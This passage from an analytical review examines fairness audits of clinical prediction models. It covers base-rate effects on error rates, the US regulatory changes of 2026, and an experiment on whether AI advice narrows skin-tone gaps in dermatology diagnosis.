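The review recommends designing each audit to look for a specific harm and checking for that harm in each group. For example, a hospital worried about missed infections could save each prediction, wait for the outcome and compare true positive rates across groups. Each group would need enough infected patients for the comparison to be reliable. If a model catches 12 of 20 infected patients in a small group, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%.

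Treatment also complicates the audit. If staff respond to a warning and prevent the patient's collapse, the warning will look false in the record, so the hospital has to document what staff did after each prediction. Chen and colleagues add that medicine has little tradition of outside inspection. Unlike aviation, it relies largely on clinicians to judge one another, so a hospital may have no established process for acting on a bad audit result.

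A model that was fair where its developers built it may not be fair elsewhere, because the new data may differ from the training data (distribution shift). In research cited by the review, chest X-ray models did well on new images from the same hospital but deteriorated rapidly on images from another. Models trained on one hospital's records also got much worse when that hospital changed its record system. An audit result therefore applies to a particular place and period, and a hospital with different patients or equipment needs its own audit.

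Some algorithms try to account for these shifts, but they generally need assumptions about what will change and by how much. When a hospital can't check those assumptions, Chen and colleagues recommend monitoring the data and retraining the model if performance falls. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *AI Developers Should Understand the Risks of Deploying Their Clinical Tools*, Ghassemi has similarly said that tools should work across settings and populations, and that the way they present advice to doctors also matters for reducing harm.

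Hospitals can judge a tool more easily if they know how its developer built it. The review recommends model cards, which are one-page summaries of a model's performance, and datasheets, which describe how people collected the data. It also proposes checklists that developers write with clinicians. A hospital can learn from a model card that the training data included few rural patients, but someone still has to read the card and decide what to do.

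Chen and colleagues want the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, to require health equity audits after a model goes on sale. They note that models that keep learning in use may need more audits than models frozen beforehand. They also point to proposals, borrowed from drug regulation, for researchers to test models against ordinary care in randomised trials and for regulators to set procedures for reporting harm and recalling models. Unlike an accuracy test, a trial would measure whether patients benefit, but it would need enough patients from each group to detect unequal benefits.

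### US rules in late 2026

The FDA had approved nearly 1,000 AI-enabled devices by October 2024, according to MIT News' *AI in health should be regulated, but don’t forget about the algorithms*. But some decision-support tools can escape FDA review because Congress removed some health software from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016, according to Scientific American.

For a short time, federal rules required something close to the review's model cards. Since January 2025, makers of certified health record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they supply, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the tool's intended patients, known risks, test results and monitoring plans. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists descriptions of the training data and whether the tool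 uses particular demographic details. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

Both requirements are about to end. In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes them. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice to Congress from its audit office, GAO. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule removes 14, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still drops the model cards.

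According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. The government expects to save $1.55 billion from HTI-5 as a whole, of which this change is one part. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, which is a good answer to the first reason. The third reason is also weak for tools outside the FDA's authority, because only the non-discrimination rule applies to them.

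Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, but a small hospital may have little bargaining power with a large supplier. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued recommendations that also put most of the burden of compliance on individual facilities, according to Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026).

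The May 2024 rule implementing Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, age, disability or sex in "patient care decision support tools", whether or not they use AI. Ghassemi called the rule an important step and said it "should dictate equity-driven improvements to the non-AI algorithms" already in use, MIT News reports. In a commentary that year, Ghassemi and coauthors noted that no regulator oversees clinical risk scores, although 65% of US physicians use decision-support tools every month.

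Ghassemi's position follows from the framework. A simple score, like a complex model, can rest on poor data or an unexplained race adjustment, with the same consequences for the patient. Simple scores are easier to inspect because they usually combine only a few variables, but that helps only if someone inspects them. Maia Hightower, a coauthor of the commentary, said that the number of tools built into medical records makes regulation hard, and she expected it to become harder under the incoming Trump administration.

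A change to another civil rights rule may bear that out. In 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. The ban on discriminatory decision tools comes from a different law, so it is unclear how much the change will affect those tools. A regulator who had to prove intent would have had little evidence in the case of the care-management algorithm, because it didn't use race and its manufacturer had a plausible reason for predicting cost.

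## Do checks by group find real unfairness, and can AI reduce it?

Differences in error rates between groups are hard to interpret because some groups' outcomes are harder to predict than others'. The 2019 study illustrates this difficulty, as the same check in two hospital settings gave results that pointed in different directions.

### What the 2019 study found

Chen and colleagues took their intensive care notes from MIMIC-III, the Boston database, which covers 53,423 admissions between 2001 and 2012. They kept only stays of more than 48 hours and left out discharge summaries, which can reveal the outcome. That left notes from 25,879 stays. The psychiatric data were 4,214 notes on 3,202 patients at a New England hospital between 2011 and 2015. They used insurance type (public, private or other) as a proxy for socioeconomic status.

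The researchers turned the notes into numbers using the 5,000 most frequent words in each dataset, giving more weight to words that were common in one note but rare in the others. For each setting, they trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. They calculated for each group the share of yes-or-no predictions that were wrong, then compared the groups with Tukey's range test, which checks every pair and adjusts for the number of comparisons.

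| Groups compared | Death in intensive care | Return to psychiatric hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | More errors for women, significant | More errors for women, not significant |
| Insurance | More errors for public insurance, significant | More errors for private insurance, significant |
| Race | Differences found in the 2018 study of the same data | Most errors for Black patients, not significant |

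In the 2021 review, Chen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that clinical prediction models do worse for women, racial and ethnic minorities and people with public insurance, but the results don't support a claim that broad. In the psychiatric hospital, the model did worse for people with private insurance. The differences by race and gender there could be due to chance, although the dataset was small enough that the test could have missed a moderate real difference. The significant results also need some caution because the 50 test sets came from the same pool of patients and overlapped, so a test that treats them as independent samples will overstate the certainty.

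The researchers also used software to sort the words in the notes into 50 topics. Psychosis was more prominent in the psychiatric notes of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, while anxiety and chronic pain were more prominent in those of white patients. Chen and colleagues thought such patterns reflected known differences between groups. But the notes contain doctors' descriptions, so the patterns could come from the patients' illnesses, the doctors' habits or both.

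### When groups start with different risks

In both insurance results, the group with the higher error rate also had the higher base rate, meaning that the outcome was more common in that group. Patients with public insurance died more often in intensive care, and patients with private insurance returned more often to the psychiatric hospital.

A model that treats everyone the same can still have different error rates across groups if their base rates differ. Suppose 5% of one group and 15% of another die. A model that always predicts survival will be wrong for 5% of the first group and 15% of the second. It is equally useless to both groups, but comparing error rates makes it look three times as bad for the second.

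The same thing happens with a useful model. If p is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate (the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags), then

error rate = p(1 − TPR) + (1 − p)FPR.

Suppose a model catches 60% of deaths and wrongly flags 2% of survivors in each of two groups. Its error rate will be 3.9% in a group where 5% of patients die and 7.7% in a group where 15% die. The error rate rises with the death rate whenever the share of deaths the model misses is larger than the share of survivors it wrongly flags, which is usually the case when deaths are rare.

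Chen and colleagues noticed the difference in base rates and suggested that people with public insurance might use intensive care more regularly because they have more chronic conditions. They then wrote that the notes give better predictions for the group that uses each setting more, which they identified as publicly insured patients in intensive care and privately insured patients in the psychiatric hospital. But those groups have the higher error rates. The explanation might work for another measure, such as how well the model ranks patients within each group, but the article compares error rates, and the difference in base rates fits those results better.

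The models may still be unfair. Patients with public insurance may die more often partly because they get worse care, and their notes may also be less informative. The true and false positive rates for each group would help separate these possibilities from the effect of the base rate. The gender result in intensive care needs the same check, since the article discusses base rates only for insurance.

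Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) generalise the objection in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They show that even the best possible model, trained on unlimited and representative data, will usually perform differently across groups when the groups really differ. For example, patients with clear symptoms might have a 1% risk of a disease and patients with ambiguous symptoms a 40% risk, whatever their group. If 10% of group A and 40% of group B have ambiguous symptoms, the most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "no" for everyone, which will be wrong for 4.9% of A and 16.6% of B. A developer with no other information about the patients could equalise the error rates only by making the model worse for A.

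Their remedy is to compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. In this example, an auditor would give more weight to ambiguous cases until they made up 40% of the population, as they do in group B. The model's error on the reweighted population would then be 16.6%, the same as for B, so the mix of symptoms explains the whole difference. If a gap remained, the auditor would have to look for another cause. Which variable to match depends on how the auditor assumes the groups differ. Matching on symptoms makes sense if the same symptoms carry the same risk in every group, and matching on the outcome makes sense if the disease causes the same symptoms in every group.

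A bad model can pass this test. When groups are matched on deaths, the model that always predicts survival shows no unexplained difference between them, though it never identifies anyone in danger. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't reliably separate a poorly fitted model from patients who are hard to predict, and they recommend using it alongside ordinary comparisons by group. They also assume that the data are representative and the labels unbiased. The cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would not meet the second condition, because its label was biased.

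### Groups that nobody thought to check

Both kinds of comparison need someone to name the groups in advance. Later work from Ghassemi's group suggests that some of the worst failures fall outside the usual categories. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from the observation that models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on data from somewhere new. Many researchers had taken this to mean that models rarely depend on misleading clues, such as a mark that appears on one hospital's X-rays of sick patients but is unrelated to illness elsewhere.

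For each of several datasets, the researchers trained hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which new examples each one got right. They then searched for a subset of the new data in which the pattern reversed. If a is the list of the models' accuracies on familiar data and b(s) the list of their accuracies on a subset s of the new data, the search looks for the s of a given size that makes

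corr(a, b(s))

as low as possible. A negative value means that models which did better on the familiar data tended to do worse on the subset.

In the chest X-ray test, the models learned from four collections of images and then had to tell whether images from a fifth showed any abnormality. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000. An overall average can hide a reversal that large if the models differ enough on the remaining images. For example, if the subset makes up three quarters of the data, a model that is right on 70% of the subset and 98% of the rest is more accurate overall than one that is right on 74% and 70%. The first model scores 77% and the second 73%, even though the first is worse for most patients.

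Ghassemi told Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range comes from the largest "reversed" subset in each test, where models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate. The 6% is for sketches of objects, and the figures for two tests on tissue slides for cancer diagnosis were about 25% and 40%. But Salaudeen and colleagues counted a subset as reversed once the correlation reached −0.3, and at that level accuracy on familiar data accounts for only 9% of the variation between models. This establishes that better models tend to do worse on these subsets, but it doesn't establish that the best model is the worst one there.

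A search for a subset where the correlation reverses will always find one, so the researchers chose each subset using one set of models and measured the correlation using different models. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal. Differences in labelling might explain some of it. If the new hospital applied a different standard for calling an X-ray abnormal, a model that had learned the old standard well could score worse than one that had learned it less well.

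The chest X-ray subset differed from the full data in its mix of sex and race, and in how many patients had certain conditions of the lining around the lungs or medical devices visible in the image. An audit by race and sex might therefore find part of the problem but would probably miss the rest. The search can't readily replace such an audit, because it needs many models and correct labels from the new hospital, and it produces a list of images rather than a description of the patients. When the researchers asked AI models to describe what the selected everyday images had in common, the answers were inconsistent. A doctor with a new patient would have no simple way to tell whether that patient belonged to the subset.

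### Can AI narrow a gap in care?

In the 2021 review, Chen and colleagues argue that developers could also use machine learning to reduce disparities, for instance by choosing problems that matter to underserved patients or by measuring unequal treatment. Their main example is from California, where hospitals weighed the sponges used to soak up blood during childbirth. According to the review, this made access to treatment more consistent and reduced disparities in obstetric haemorrhage (severe bleeding). Chen and colleagues hope models could do the same.

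The California change involved no AI, so it supports only the first half of the argument, that replacing individual judgement with a standard measurement can reduce a disparity. A model that learned what counts as heavy bleeding from past decisions about which women to treat could repeat the bias in those decisions, a problem a weighing scale doesn't have. Consistency isn't enough to make a model fair either, since the cost algorithm applied one rule to everybody and still put sicker Black patients behind healthier white ones.

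More direct evidence comes from an experiment with Ghassemi as last author. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI advice helps people diagnose skin disease equally well on light and dark skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures below come from the December 2025 preprint.

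The researchers gave 623 lay people 12 photographs each and asked whether each image showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Half the images showed dark skin. For every participant, the AI was right on ten images and wrong on two. The researchers also asked 153 primary care doctors to do the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Participants saw the AI's answer alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a written rationale from GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. Some made their own diagnosis first, and others saw the AI's answer first.

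Average accuracy rose in both groups, and the gap between skin tones shrank:

| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Skin-tone gap without AI | Skin-tone gap with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 69.7% | 75.8% | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Doctors (first diagnosis) | 11.5% | about 33% | 4.6 points | 2.9 points |

There is strong evidence that AI improved accuracy, but weaker evidence that it narrowed the gap. For lay people, the gap was statistically significant without AI and not significant with it, but that doesn't show that the change itself was significant. The confidence intervals for the two gaps overlap a good deal. For doctors, the gap wasn't significant with or without AI. Xu and colleagues trained the lay people's AI to perform similarly on light and dark skin, but they didn't test an ordinary model for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much that training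 helped.

Lay people improved mainly by following the AI. With the written rationale, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the answer alone, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The people who deferred most had been less accurate on their own, so those who most needed help were the easiest to mislead. In an interview for Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Ghassemi attributed the overall gain to a very good model for the task.

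These figures allow a rough estimate of how good the model has to be. If it is right with probability q, and people respond as they did in the experiment, the written rationale changes their accuracy by

13.4q − 21.1(1 − q) points.

This is positive only if q is above about 61%. A model that was right on 85% of images of light skin and 60% of images of dark skin would raise lay people's accuracy by about 8 points for light skin and slightly lower it for dark skin, widening the gap. In an earlier experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues discuss, an AI with 84% accuracy reduced the gap in doctors' accuracy between skin tones, and one with 47% accuracy increased it.

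Wrong advice from the AI barely changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. But part of the reason may be that doctors got only 11.5% of first diagnoses right without help, so on most images they had no correct answer to abandon. The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence for the protective effect of expertise, because the students did the same task and deferred to the AI more often.

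The protection also seemed to depend on when doctors saw the AI's answer. When they saw it, along with a written rationale, before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. That figure is very uncertain because the 153 doctors were split across eight versions of the experiment, with only about 19 in each. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

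The experiment shows that a good model can help people diagnose conditions from photographs more accurately, and perhaps more equally. The participants didn't have the patients' medical histories and couldn't examine them, and no patient received treatment as a result. GPT-4V is also old now, and newer models may write better or more persuasive explanations.

### Do researchers consider all five stages?

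In *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework's five stages and a second framework, for bias in language software, to review 201 papers from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental health conditions from text, most often depression from social media posts. For each stage, they counted how many papers mentioned bias or clinical usefulness.

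They found that 107 papers discussed data collection, 69 model development, 60 problem selection, 45 outcome definition and 31 post-deployment matters. Only five discussed all five stages, and 37 raised none of these issues. This may be partly because only 76 papers had an author with a medical affiliation. It is also understandable that few papers discussed post-deployment matters for systems that no clinic has used, but the choice of label affects all of these systems.

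Bleuze and colleagues counted statements regardless of content, so a paper that admitted a bias and one that claimed to have removed it would both qualify. The counts measure what researchers discuss, not whether they built fairer models or whether any patient benefited.
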